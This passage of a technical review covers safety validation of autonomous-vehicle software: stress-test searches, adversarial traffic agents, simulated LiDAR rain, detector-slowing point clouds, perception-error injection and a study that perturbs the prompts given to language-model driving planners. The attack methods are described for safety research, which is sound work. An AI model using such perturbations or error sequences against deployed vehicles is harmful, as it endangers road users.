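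| Rear-end | 52.46% | 56.21% |
| Lane change | 26.47% | 21.90% |
| Other | 21.07% | 21.89% |

The paper lists 20.07% for California's last group, but the figure must be 21.07% for the total to reach 100% and for it to match the distances the team calculated.

Agreement on three shares is weak evidence that the crashes are realistic. The shares must add up to 100%, so only two can vary freely, and the team chose the weight using the same figures it then used to judge the match. The shares also don't cover speeds, causes or how often crashes happen. A search could match all three shares with manoeuvres that no real driver would make. California's reports include crashes on city streets, while the simulation has only a straight multi-lane road.

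The differences behind the choice of 0.8 are also small. The distance from the California figures was 7.41 percentage points at *λ* = 0.5, 10.52 at 0.6, 8.98 at 0.7, 5.97 at 0.8 and 7.61 at 0.9. With about a thousand crashes, chance moves a share near 50% by one or two percentage points, so 0.8 is hardly distinguishable from 0.5 or 0.9.

The way the crashes are grouped raises a larger doubt about the match with California's figures. The simulated rear-end share, 56.21%, corresponds exactly to the 611 crashes in which a vehicle behind the tested car in the same lane hit it. The 296 crashes with a vehicle ahead in the same lane must therefore be in the other two groups. Accident statistics normally count both kinds as rear-end crashes, whichever vehicle is automated. If California's figures do so too, the comparable simulated share could be as high as 83% and would no longer match them.

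### Solving small scenes and combining them

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) handles several vehicles while still accounting for likelihood. The tested car turns left at a T-junction onto a two-lane road, where traffic has right of way. All vehicles follow the IDM, with added yielding rules that rely on turn signals. At each 0.18-second step, another vehicle can depart from its normal behaviour in six ways.

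| Disturbance | Probability per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Slow down or speed up by an extra 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 each |
| Slow down or speed up by an extra 3 m/s² | 0.001 each |
| Switch the turn signal on or off | 0.001 |
| Change its mind about turning | 0.001 |

They made these numbers up in the absence of data and note that real driving should supply them.

The method looks for the whole range of failures, each in proportion to its likelihood, where ordinary AST looks for the single likeliest one. It needs one quantity, *v*(*s*), the probability that a run which has reached state *s* will end in a collision. With *v* known, the solver chooses each disturbance *x* with probability

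*p*(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′) / *v*(*s*)

where *s*′ is the state that *x* leads to. Suppose a driver speeds up with probability 0.02, after which a collision has a chance of 0.2, and otherwise carries on, after which the chance is 0.001. The products are 0.004 and 0.00098, so the solver makes the driver speed up in 80% of runs instead of 2%. Corso and colleagues prove that if *v* is exact, this rule produces every failure as often as it would appear among real failures.

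For two vehicles, they calculate *v* by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the collisions. A collision has *v* = 1, and a safe ending has *v* = 0. Any other state has the average *v* of the states that can follow it, weighted by the likelihood of the disturbances that lead there. Rounding position and speed to 15 values each gives 900 states per vehicle, hence 810,000 for a pair. Five vehicles would have about 6 × 10¹⁴, far too many to list. The method therefore breaks up the scene:

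1. It solves a separate small scene for each of the four other vehicles, containing only that vehicle and the tested car.
2. A neural network estimates *v* for the full scene as a weighted average of the four small solutions and a fifth estimate that it learns from scratch. The weights depend on the state, so the vehicle that matters most at that moment can dominate.
3. The solver runs the full scene, choosing disturbances with the current estimate.
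4. Training adjusts the network to predict how those runs ended, after correcting for how much more often the solver chose each disturbance than real drivers would. The cycle then repeats.

The fifth estimate and the weights are there because the small scenes leave out how the other vehicles affect one another.

Four vehicles with seven options each still give 2,401 combinations per step. The team cut this to 28 by letting only one vehicle depart from normal behaviour in each step. Two drivers can still err in consecutive steps, a fifth of a second apart, but the search cannot find crashes that require both to err in the same step.

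| Method | Failure rate, two vehicles | Log-likelihood | Failure rate, five vehicles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally often | 5.0% | −5.29 | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | −0.45 | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming, with decomposition for five vehicles | 16.7% | −0.66 | 22.2% | −0.95 |

With five vehicles, decomposition produced failures about 200 times as often as random simulation, but only seven times as often as choosing all disturbances with equal probability. In the two-vehicle scene, plain dynamic programming produced failures three times as often as equal choice. The crashes from equal choice were far less believable, however. The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per time step, since an equal choice among the seven options would average −5.27 under the team's model.

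If *v* were exact, the solver's failures would have the same average likelihood as those from random simulation. The solver's value is −0.66, against −0.31 for random simulation, so it still tends to produce somewhat unlikely crashes. Over ten steps, that gap makes a typical sequence from the solver about 30 times less likely than one from random simulation.

In a sample failure with two vehicles, the other driver accelerated early, and the tested car turned into its path because it had assumed the other vehicle would keep a constant speed. In a failure with five vehicles, the last vehicle from the left switched on its turn signal but drove straight on, and the tested car began its turn too soon. Although the signal was misleading, an engineer can still act on this result by making the car wait until a signalling vehicle has started to slow down.

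The method requires more from the simulator than AST does because it needs access to the state of the scene. It also assumes that the tested car's next action depends only on that state. Software that stores earlier detections, such as a tracker, breaks this assumption unless its memory is included in the state, which increases the number of states again.

### Adversarial traffic agents

More recent studies have mostly trained other road users to attack the tested car, with little regard for how likely the attack is. In *Adversarial Stress Test for Autonomous Vehicle via Series Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024) control a single opponent in the CARLA simulator, either an oncoming vehicle when the tested car turns left or a pedestrian at a crossing. They train a series of attackers, rewarding each one for crashes that differ from those in a store of earlier crashes.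 After each round, they add the new crashes to the store and remove those most similar to the rest.

The method compares two crashes using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses their sequences of positions and speeds in time until they match as closely as possible, then averages the remaining differences. It can therefore compare runs of different lengths, and two crashes count as nearly the same if they involve the same manoeuvre at slightly different paces.

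The reward also rises with the share of the run that is critical under RSS, whether or not the run ends in a crash. However, the formula of Cai and colleagues, as printed, counts a moment as critical if either the distance along the road or the distance across it is too short, while RSS requires both to be too short. Under the printed formula, overtaking another car with ample room to the side would count as critical.

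Cai and colleagues report that their attackers found more crashes that were the tested car's fault, and a wider variety of them, than the methods they compared against. Their method has no probability model. Penalties for harsh acceleration and for breaking traffic rules limit the attackers' behaviour, but they don't rank the crashes by likelihood. Other searches that control traffic use different substitutes for a probability model.

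| Study | Weighs likelihood? | What limits the other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues (2020) | Yes | An assumed probability for each disturbance |
| Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) | No | A fixed set of manoeuvres |
| Trinh and colleagues (2024) | No | A reward for keeping clear of each other |
| Cai and colleagues (2024) | No | Penalties for harsh acceleration and rule-breaking |
| Humeniuk and colleagues (2026) | No | Crashes count only if the attacker had left a safe distance |
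| Li, Deng and Sun (2026) | No | Terms for comfort and realistic driving |

These limits can make each manoeuvre look reasonable without making the sequence likely. Five drivers may each brake or change lane in an ordinary way, yet box in the tested car through coordination that almost never occurs in real traffic. Engineers can use such crashes to look for design faults, but not to prioritise fixes by how often each fault would matter.

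Chang (2026), in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, is working on the related problem of understanding what an attacker has learned. The setting is again a simulated highway with MOBIL lane changes, where an agent learns to drive irrationally around a car with adaptive cruise control. Chang aims to take methods that make a learned strategy readable and extend them to continuous control tasks such as driving.

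### Stress tests of language-model planners

On a busy highway, AST can also change the planner's description of the traffic instead of the traffic itself. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models as drivers on a simulated four-lane road. At each step, the model receives a written description of its own car and the five nearest vehicles, then chooses one of five actions: change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, accelerate, decelerate or make no change.

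The solver, Monte Carlo tree search, edits this description. It sets a cautious or an aggressive driving style and can then remove the positions, speeds, accelerations or lane details, add small errors to the numbers, shuffle the order of the facts, or leave out worked examples. There are 240 possible combinations. For each one it tries, the solver queries the model five times and scores how much the answers disagree. Its reward is the change in that score, so the total reward equals the final disagreement score. In another version, the score depends on how badly the chosen action turns out, including whether it causes a crash.

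Chakraborty and colleagues do not account for likelihood either. They penalise the loss of every sensor reading equally, though they note that the reward could penalise the loss of a reliable sensor more.

They ran the search on 20 varied traffic scenes with three open models. When the search covered every combination, Llama gave at least three different answers in five tries for 60% of them, Dolphin for 52% and Qwen for 24%. Some changes made a model switch from one consistent answer to another. In one scene, Llama always chose to accelerate when the prompt asked for an aggressive style, had noisy numbers and left out position, acceleration and lane details. It always chose to decelerate when the prompt asked for a cautious style, shuffled the facts and gave no examples. The style instruction may account for part of that difference. In another scene, where a vehicle was merging close by,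 Qwen sometimes chose to move left and sometimes to slow down, and removing positions or speeds made its answers more varied.

Searches that covered only a quarter of the combinations found similar shares of unstable prompts, for example 63% and 61% with Llama and 20% with Qwen. The team concludes that a partial search is enough to characterise a model. But a random quarter of the combinations should contain about the same share, so these figures don't show that the tree search was better than chance at finding unstable prompts.

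Disagreement between answers also need not lead to a crash, since slowing down and changing lane may both be safe. The team used the results to choose harmful descriptions to give Qwen during ten complete drives. Descriptions chosen for bad outcomes could lead to crashes, but not consistently, which the team attributes to having only 20 scenes to draw on. Descriptions chosen for disagreement made no clear difference to how well Qwen drove.

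## Disturbing LiDAR data to break tracking and prediction

Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the planner's description of the traffic. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues had earlier applied AST in a similar way to raw sensor data. They replayed recorded drives, added simulated rain to the LiDAR measurements, and searched for the most likely rain that would make the software lose track of another vehicle or badly mispredict its path.

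In the crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues, the solver changes what actually happens in the scene to cause a collision. In the replayed drives, every vehicle follows its recorded path regardless of the software's output, so the search looks instead for large errors in the software's estimate of the world. Recorded traffic also removes the need to model how people drive, a weak point of the crosswalk and highway searches.

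The search loop stays much the same. Perception software has a hidden internal state, so the solver controls the simulation through random seeds. A fourth simulator function, *IsFailure*, compares the software's estimates with the true positions in the dataset. The reward has the usual three cases but omits the optional distance term. The solver uses Monte Carlo tree search with double progressive widening and runs for at most 2,000 iterations per scene.

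### The detector, the tracker and the predictor

The system under test consisted of three published modules. The test scenes come from the nuScenes dataset. Each lasts 20 seconds and contains 20 LiDAR sweeps per second, along with the true bounding box of every vehicle. Delecki and colleagues used the 123 clear-weather scenes in the validation set, so the modules had not trained on them and the only rain was simulated.

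The detector is PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018). It sorts the LiDAR points into vertical columns, and a neural network turns the columns into boxes around objects.

The tracker is AB3DMOT, from Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*. For each new sweep, it goes through four steps:

1. A Kalman filter predicts where each tracked vehicle should now be, assuming constant velocity.
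2. The tracker pairs these predictions with the new detections, by overlap or distance, and rejects pairs that fit too poorly.
3. For each pair, the filter takes a weighted average of prediction and detection. The weights depend on how uncertain each one is, whereas the crosswalk car's alpha-beta tracker used fixed weights.
4. An unmatched detection becomes a new track only if it finds matches in the following frames. An unmatched track survives for a set number of frames before the tracker deletes it.

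The predictor is CoverNet (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019), which assigns a probability to each path in a predefined set. Fewer than 2,000 paths were enough to come within 2 m of the six-second drives in a large sample. CoverNet assumes that the tracker's output is good enough for self-driving, and the search looks for LiDAR disturbances that make this assumption false.

A tracking failure occurs when a vehicle's estimated position is more than 2 m off or the tracker loses the vehicle. A prediction failure occurs when the end of the predicted path is more than 15 m from where the vehicle actually went. This threshold was chosen to catch cases where the software gets a driver's intention wrong. In the large test, CoverNet's five most probable paths all had to miss by more than 15 m. Errors that also occurred without rain did not count.

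### Fifteen missing points

Delecki and colleagues first illustrated the method on one vehicle, which was turning left while passing out of the LiDAR's view. Each LiDAR point on the vehicle disappears with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If *n* of *m* points disappear, the likelihood is

0.1ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Removing one more point changes a factor in the likelihood from 0.9 to 0.1, which divides the likelihood by nine and lowers its logarithm by ln 9, or about 2.2. The most likely failure is therefore the one that removes the fewest points over the whole run.

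Early in the search, the solver removed points at every step. Later, it left the first two steps unchanged and removed 15 points from the front of the vehicle at the third, which lowered the log-likelihood by about 33. The detector still found the vehicle but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet predicted that it would drive off in the opposite direction.

For comparison, the team adapted an attack called Iterative Salience Occlusion, which uses the detector's internals to find and remove the points that contribute most to a detection. It removed 112 points, some at every step, at a cost of about 246. The detector never found the vehicle, so its motion could not be predicted. Under the removal model, the 15-point failure is about 10⁹² times as likely as this one. Most of that gap comes from the two methods' different aims, since the occlusion attack treats each step separately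 and does not try to keep the likelihood high.

On a vehicle with 150 points, the model removes about 15 on average. Removing none is the most probable single pattern, but it occurs in only about one draw in seven million because there are vastly more ways to remove about 15 points. A random run would therefore have scattered gaps at every step, unlike the clean sequence that the search returned.

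The published designs of the later modules suggest how the reversed heading got through. A reversed box can still have the right position and size, so it passes the 2 m test. Detectors sometimes reverse a vehicle's heading, and averaging two opposite headings would leave the box pointing sideways. To avoid this, Weng and colleagues' tracker turns the track's heading by 180 degrees before averaging if it differs from the detected heading by more than 90 degrees. This keeps the box aligned with the road, but it also lets one bad detection reverse a correct track.

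CoverNet assumes that the heading it receives is correct. Its input is an image of the scene, rotated so that the vehicle's heading points up (*Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*, 2020). If the heading is reversed, a path predicted as straight ahead therefore runs backwards. Over a six-second forecast, a car moving straight at only 1.25 m/s would end up 15 m from its predicted position.

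Such a fault might last for a single frame, because the next correct detection would reverse the track's heading again. The tracker could prevent it by checking a reversed heading against the vehicle's recent direction of travel before accepting it.

### Simulating rain in a point cloud

For the large test, the team replaced the random removals with a physics-based rain model from Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. LISA takes a clear-weather point cloud and a rain rate in millimetres per hour, and processes each point as follows:

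1. It uses the rain rate to estimate the number and sizes of the droplets in the air, and from these how much laser light the rain scatters.
2. It calculates the strength of the object's echo as *ρ*e^(−2*αR*)/*R*², where *ρ* is the object's reflectivity, *R* its distance and *α* the loss of light per metre. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back.
3. It places larger droplets at random in the beam and finds the one with the strongest echo.
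4. If both echoes are too weak to detect, the point disappears. If the droplet's echo is stronger, the point jumps to the droplet. Otherwise the point stays, but it is dimmer and has a random distance error that grows as the echo weakens.

Kilic and colleagues checked their value of *α* against an established formula for rain, 1.45 × (rain rate)^0.64 decibels per kilometre. By this formula, rain at 40 mm/h removes about 30% of the light from an object 50 m away, compared with 9% at 5 mm/h. With their sensor range of 120 m, a dark surface that reflects 10% of the light disappears beyond 40 m in clear air and about 35 m in rain at 40 mm/h. Loss of light alone therefore removes mostly distant or dark surfaces, while droplets add false points close to the sensor.

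Delecki and colleagues modified LISA to accept a random seed and to return the log-likelihood of the rain it sampled. The solver could choose rain rates of 20, 30 or 40 mm/h in one version of the test and 5, 10 or 15 mm/h in another. They describe no term for how rare each rain rate is, so "most likely" refers only to the pattern of disturbed points. The model also treats every sweep as independent, although a drop of water on the sensor's cover would block the same beams for many sweeps.

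LISA may also be too harsh. Kilic and colleagues tested three detectors on clear scenes, similar scenes with simulated rain, and scenes recorded in real rain. The scores are mean average precision, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

| Detector | Clear weather | Real rain | LISA rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 40.0 | 28.9 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 48.5 | 31.8 |
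| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 42.2 | 35.4 |

Simulated rain lowered the scores by 28 to 32 points and real rain by 16 to 22. The real rain fell on different scenes and may have been lighter, so the comparison is rough. Kilic and colleagues say a rigorous check would need scans of the same scene with and without rain, which no public dataset offered.

In another of their tests, simulated rain lowered PointPillars' score from 74.8 to 29.2, but PV-RCNN's only from 79.4 to 56.3. They explain that missing points can remove whole columns in PointPillars. Delecki and colleagues therefore combined a possibly exaggerated rain model with a detector unusually sensitive to it, which probably raised their failure rates.

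### Failures across 123 scenes

The team compared AST with the occlusion attack and with random search, which drew the same number of rain sequences and kept the most likely failure. The last column gives the average number of times the software had observed the vehicle before the failure.

| Failures counted | Search | Scenes with a failure | Observations before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and prediction, heavy rain | AST | 51.2% | 7.5 |
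| | Random | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Tracking and prediction, lighter rain | AST | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| | Random | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| Tracking and prediction, no rain | Occlusion attack | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Prediction only, lighter rain | AST | 29.3% | 9.5 |
| | Random | 21.9% | 16.5 |

The percentages here are the share of scenes in which at least one of up to 2,000 attempts produced a failure, not failure rates on real roads.

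In heavy rain, AST found failures in about 63 scenes and random search in about 31, a gap too large to be chance. In the prediction-only test, the gap was about nine scenes, which could be partly due to chance because there is only one figure per method. AST's prediction failures were also more likely under the rain model than random search's, partly because they were shorter and each additional step of rain lowers the total log-likelihood.

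Early failures may also be easier to cause. AB3DMOT starts each new track with a velocity of zero, so its first estimates depend heavily on the next few detections.

The occlusion attack found the most failures, but it removed an average of 8.1% of the affected vehicle's points. The reported average for AST in heavy rain is 0.04%, which would be less than one point on most cars. If that figure is right, most of AST's failures in heavy rain came from distance errors and false points, not missing ones. But the figure may be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case AST removed about 4%, or half as much as the attack.

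On a desktop computer with one graphics card, AST took an average of 90 minutes per scene, random search 60 and the occlusion attack 200, so one AST search of all 123 scenes takes nearly eight days. Random search ran the same number of iterations as AST in less time, but giving it 50% more iterations to match AST's computing time would probably not have closed the gap in heavy rain.

### Why tracking fails before prediction

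When both tracking and prediction failures counted, the methods found only tracking failures. The predictor needs a track, and the poor detections that would mislead it usually break the track first. During a gap in detections, the tracker estimates the vehicle's position from its last estimated velocity. If that velocity is wrong by 2 m/s, the position error reaches the 2 m limit after one second, and the run ends before a bad prediction can develop.

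Prediction failures were nevertheless common. When the search ignored tracking failures, it found prediction failures in 29.3% of scenes, close to the 31.7% rate for tracking failures in the same rain. The combined test alone would have revealed a weak tracker but no problem with the predictor. The occlusion attack found no prediction failures.

In one prediction failure, the recording car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle just to its left starts to move straight ahead. The software predicts this correctly without rain. With the rain that AST chose, the detected boxes make the vehicle appear to be turning right, and CoverNet predicts that it will cut in front of the waiting car. Delecki and colleagues warn that such an error could cause a sudden, unnecessary stop in traffic. Here the car was already stopped, so the error would at most have delayed its start.

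That example shows the main limitation of an open-loop test. The recorded scene continues regardless of the software's output, so the test cannot show whether a planner would have braked, or whether braking would have caused a crash. The fixed thresholds don't measure danger either. A 2 m error matters far more if it moves a vehicle from the next lane into the car's own than if the vehicle is 60 m away and driving off. Delecki and colleagues say that manufacturers and policymakers should set these thresholds.

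### Weather beyond simulated rain

The experiments cover only rain, although LISA can also simulate snow and fog. Testing each kind of weather separately would still leave mixtures untested. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points out that the intensity at which fog alone or rain alone makes a detector fail does not show which mixtures of the two are safe.

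In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five LiDAR detectors, including PointPillars, on two datasets recorded in snow and found that detection improved as snowfall became heavier. Falling snow added noise, and filtering it out raised the average score on the snowier dataset by 6.7%. But cars in the heavy-snow scenes also returned more LiDAR points, which helped the detectors more than the noise hurt them.

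Yang and Bos suspect that snow on a car enlarges its surface and reflects laser light in more directions, though they have not tested this. Simulators that model only particles in the air miss such effects. The hypothesis doesn't apply directly to rain, but LISA has the same limitation because it models rain in the air but not wet surfaces.

Cameras have different weaknesses. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that fog and a low sun affected camera-based detectors most, and that the effect grew with distance. An AST search on camera images would need to control the light as well as the rain.

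### Newer trackers and predictors

All three modules in the 2022 test are now old, and the tracker, AB3DMOT, was weak even then. *A two-stage data association approach for 3D Multi-object Tracking* (2021) lists its nuScenes score as 0.151, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and lists 0.550 for another Kalman-filter tracker with the same detector. The second tracker matched predictions to detections by Mahalanobis distance instead of overlap, so a better matching rule might have prevented some of the failures that AST found.

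The newer tracker FutrTrack (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) combines cameras with LiDAR, smooths each vehicle's boxes over several frames, and uses no explicit motion model. It scored 0.747 on the nuScenes test set. Its smoothing might correct a box that reverses for one frame, but a high score on ordinary recordings is weak evidence of robustness in bad weather. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) notes that nuScenes lacks labelled scenes for testing trackers in such weather, and that nobody had yet tested single-object LiDAR trackers this way.

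Tests that cover detection and tracking together are also rare. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 17 studies of LiDAR perception, only two of which tested a detector with a tracker. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes systematic robustness tests of camera-LiDAR fusion systems as limited.

Predictors have received more attention. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five recent neural networks that forecast six seconds ahead from five seconds of tracked motion. Random errors typical of a car's own sensors made the predictions only slightly worse. Larger errors, such as those in positions that other vehicles report by radio, made them up to six times worse.

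Cleaning the input with a Kalman filter still left errors up to four times as large as normal. Retraining the networks on noisy data worked better, keeping errors to at most 1.2 times normal at noise levels they had trained on and 1.5 times normal at higher ones. This suggests that CoverNet's weakness could come partly from a lack of noisy training data. But Salehi and colleagues drew their noise at random, and in the heavy-rain test AST found failures in twice as many scenes as random draws did. The retrained networks might still fail under a sequence of errors chosen to disrupt their predictions.

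### Point clouds that slow detection

A detector can also fail by producing its output too late. The replay test of Delecki and colleagues can't reveal this, because it advances the recording only after the modules have finished. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay in two open-source driving stacks, Apollo and Autoware. On a sample of nuScenes scenes, where a new sweep arrives every 50 milliseconds, Apollo's LiDAR detection took an average of 116 milliseconds, and the software dropped 52.7% of the sweeps.

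Pham and colleagues then changed the point clouds to make detection slower. Detectors of this type propose many candidate boxes and remove the overlapping ones, which can take time proportional to the square of the number of candidates. The changes were meant to create more candidates without hiding any real vehicle. They added noise just outside each object's box, copied objects 3 m away, or moved objects closer together.

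Noise slowed PointPillars, the detector used in Apollo, by up to 6.2 milliseconds on average, while extra objects had almost no effect. Noise slowed CenterPoint, the detector used in Autoware, by up to 3.9 milliseconds, and extra objects slowed it by up to 11.5 milliseconds, which raised the share of dropped sweeps to 16.25%. Moving the objects closer together made both detectors drop fewer sweeps.

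The dropped sweeps had little effect on prediction. With PointPillars, the final predicted position shifted by at most 0.34 m on average, far below the 15 m that Delecki and colleagues required for a failure. The software never lost more than two sweeps in a row, and only 18.5% of the cars in the scenes were moving, so there was little motion to predict incorrectly.

The result was worse in a demonstration that ran the whole Autoware stack in a simulator. The car changed lanes without trouble among eight other vehicles. After Pham and colleagues added four more, the share of sweeps that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never moved again, even when the lane change was safe.

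They traced this to the tracker, which deletes an object after more than a second without a detection. When the object reappears, it has no history, so its predicted path is poor and the planner keeps starting again. A gap that long is far worse than two missing sweeps, which may explain why the nuScenes test showed so little harm. None of these changes has an assigned probability, so the results show that crowded scenes can slow a stack down but not how often this would happen.

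### Detection loss and collisions on a real car

The timing of a perception error also affects whether it leads to a collision. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 31 kinds of change to recorded LiDAR data. They then applied those that could be computed fast enough to live sensor data from a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove past parked vehicles at 20 km/h, using software that detects objects by grouping nearby points. The table compares the average share of detections that remained in the recording with the results on the road, at up to three strengths.

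| Change to the LiDAR data | Detections kept in the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38.0% | Passed at one strength, failed at two |
| Random thinning of points | 73.9% | Passed at the highest strength |
| Simplified rain | 91.1% | Failed at all three strengths |
| Isolated strong noise | 96.5% | Failed at all three strengths |

Across all the changes, the loss of detections was only moderately correlated with failure on the road (0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and position errors had no clear relationship with failure. Each road result appears to come from a single drive, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance. The study's physics-based rain model took about 0.85 seconds per point cloud, more than four times the limit for live use, so the drives used a simpler approximation of rain.

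In the drives the car completed, it detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m, averaged over each drive. But it briefly lost and regained vehicles from one frame to the next, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think this flicker kept the planner from settling on a stable path. An average over frames doesn't distinguish scattered misses from the same number of consecutive misses just as the car passes an obstacle.

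## Injecting perception errors into a moving car and estimating the risk

A perception error is dangerous only if it changes what the car does. The replayed LiDAR drives could not show this, because the recording plays on regardless of the software's output. In a closed-loop test, the solver might shift a vehicle's reported position by half a metre or leave the vehicle out. The planner acts on the false report while the car moves through the true scene, where it may hit something. The crosswalk tests worked this way with noisy pedestrian positions, as did Warner and colleagues' tests of commercial truck software.

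Closed-loop testing also gives the car a chance to recover from a perception error. Suppose a vehicle disappears from the planner's input for half a second in two scenarios, which would get the same score if only missed detections were counted. In the first, the vehicle is 60 m ahead in the same lane, and the car may speed up briefly and then brake normally once the vehicle reappears. In the second, the vehicle is oncoming and the car is waiting to turn across its path, so the car may start the turn during that half second.

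### Collisions despite high perception scores

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for perception outputs that score well by the usual measures but still make a car break driving rules, in practice by colliding. Their objective resembles that of AST, but they seek the collision-causing error sequence with the highest perception score instead of the highest likelihood. They used the nuScenes detection score, which combines the share of objects detected and the size of the errors in their bounding boxes, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

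The search has two stages. The first hides one vehicle from the car for the whole run. If the car crashes, the search shortens the period of missing detections by repeated halving until it finds roughly the shortest one that still causes a crash. The second stage makes small random changes, restoring some of the missing detections and adding slight errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

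The team tested two planners in five CARLA scenes. One follows its lane using the IDM, and the other calculates a path by optimisation. Before the tests, the team tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 runs per scene with errors drawn at random from a statistical model of the detector's usual errors.

| Scene | Planner | Missed detections | Mean position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
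| Following a vehicle | IDM | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | IDM | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stopped vehicle | Optimisation | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | Optimisation | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn across traffic | Optimisation | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

Every case in the table ends in a collision. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of the real detector's scores on recorded data. In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 6 cm were enough to cause the collision. Vehicle following was much harder to disrupt because the car only has to adjust its speed, so the search had to hide almost a third of the detections.

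The errors clustered when the car was close to the vehicle it hit, and the search added none to the car's perception of most other vehicles. This helps to explain the high scores, since a real detector makes small errors everywhere, while the search made errors only where they did harm. The result shows that a high average score over a scene doesn't rule out a few badly timed errors, but it doesn't show that a good detector is as dangerous as a bad one.

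Sadeghi and colleagues tried a stricter score that also penalises the longest unbroken gap in a vehicle's detections, because a tracker can usually bridge scattered misses. This did not solve the problem. In the overtaking scene, the car still crashed after the search cut the missed detections from 22 to 2 and doubled the mean position error to 0.21 m. Some sequences shifted a vehicle's box a little further in each frame, which a tracker can mistake for motion.

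Sadeghi and colleagues call their simulation "open-loop" because the other vehicles follow fixed paths, but the car replans and moves in response to the errors. They saw very little difference from a full simulation in these scenes, where the vehicles hardly interact. In dense traffic, other drivers might brake and prevent some of the collisions.

### Learning the disturbance model

These searches need a probability for each error, which a detailed simulator often doesn't supply. Even if the noise in a camera image is known, the resulting error in a vehicle's estimated position depends on how the perception software processes the image. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, part of a project that Stanford University carried out for the insurer Allstate from September 2020 to June 2021.

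They proposed learning the disturbance model in two phases. In the first, the simulator runs with its sensors and the perception software switched on, and records the true state of the scene and the error in the perceived state. A mixture density network, a type of neural network, then learns to predict the probability distribution of the error from the true state. The distribution is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, so it can have more than one peak, and it can widen as an obstacle gets further away.

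In the second phase, AST gets both the errors and their likelihoods from the learned model. The simulator no longer has to render images or point clouds, and the search chooses a few numbers per road user instead of thousands of pixels or LiDAR points. Scenes from the search can then go back into the first phase to improve the model.

The evidence that this works comes only from tests with artificial noise, not errors from real sensors. Moss and colleagues added Gaussian errors of known size to positions and speeds and checked whether the network recovered them. In one setting, the mismatch between the learned and true distributions was 0.16 (zero is a perfect match), compared with 21.9 for Gaussians with randomly chosen parameters. That baseline is easy to beat, and Gaussian noise is the easiest case for a network that outputs Gaussians.

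The artificial noise was also large. The position errors at the intersections had a variance of 10. If the unit is metres, the typical error would be 3.2 m, ten times that of the 2018 crosswalk test. Because the learned model depends only on the present state, it treats a long-lasting error as a series of independent errors, as the simpler noise models do.

### Making the search cheaper

The project used six scenes based on US government data about situations that often precede crashes, including a crossing, a highway merge and a pedestrian crosswalk. Tree search made an IDM car collide far more often than random errors did. The car collided in 34% of runs with tree search and 0.54% with random errors at the crossing, and in 70% and 19% at the crosswalk. Tree search did not always find a more probable collision, though, and when a vehicle stopped on the highway, the most probable collisions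 from the two methods had about the same probability.

Moss and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the number of runs. At each step, the first added one point for every metre the gap between the car and the other road user had shrunk. Over a run, these points add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. If the two start 40 m apart and end 5 m apart, the run earns 35 points whatever happens in between, so the solver cannot gain extra points by repeatedly widening and closing the gap.

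This made almost no difference. On the highway with the stopping vehicle, the share of runs with a collision rose from 7.5% to 8.6%, an increase far smaller than the variation between repetitions. This is probably because tree search scores whole runs, and the score of a safe run already included the final distance.

The second change, which had a large effect, was to train a reinforcement learner to cause collisions, then have tree search use its choices instead of random draws when completing a run. To keep the car a black box, the team gave some of the learners only the distance to the other vehicle or the closing speed, and these worked about as well as learners given the full state.

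| Search (stopping vehicle on a highway) | Runs with a collision | Log-likelihood of the likeliest collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with random completion | 7.5% | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 97% to 99% | −791 to −155 |
| Tree search with learned completion | 98% to 100% | −0.14 to 0.44 |

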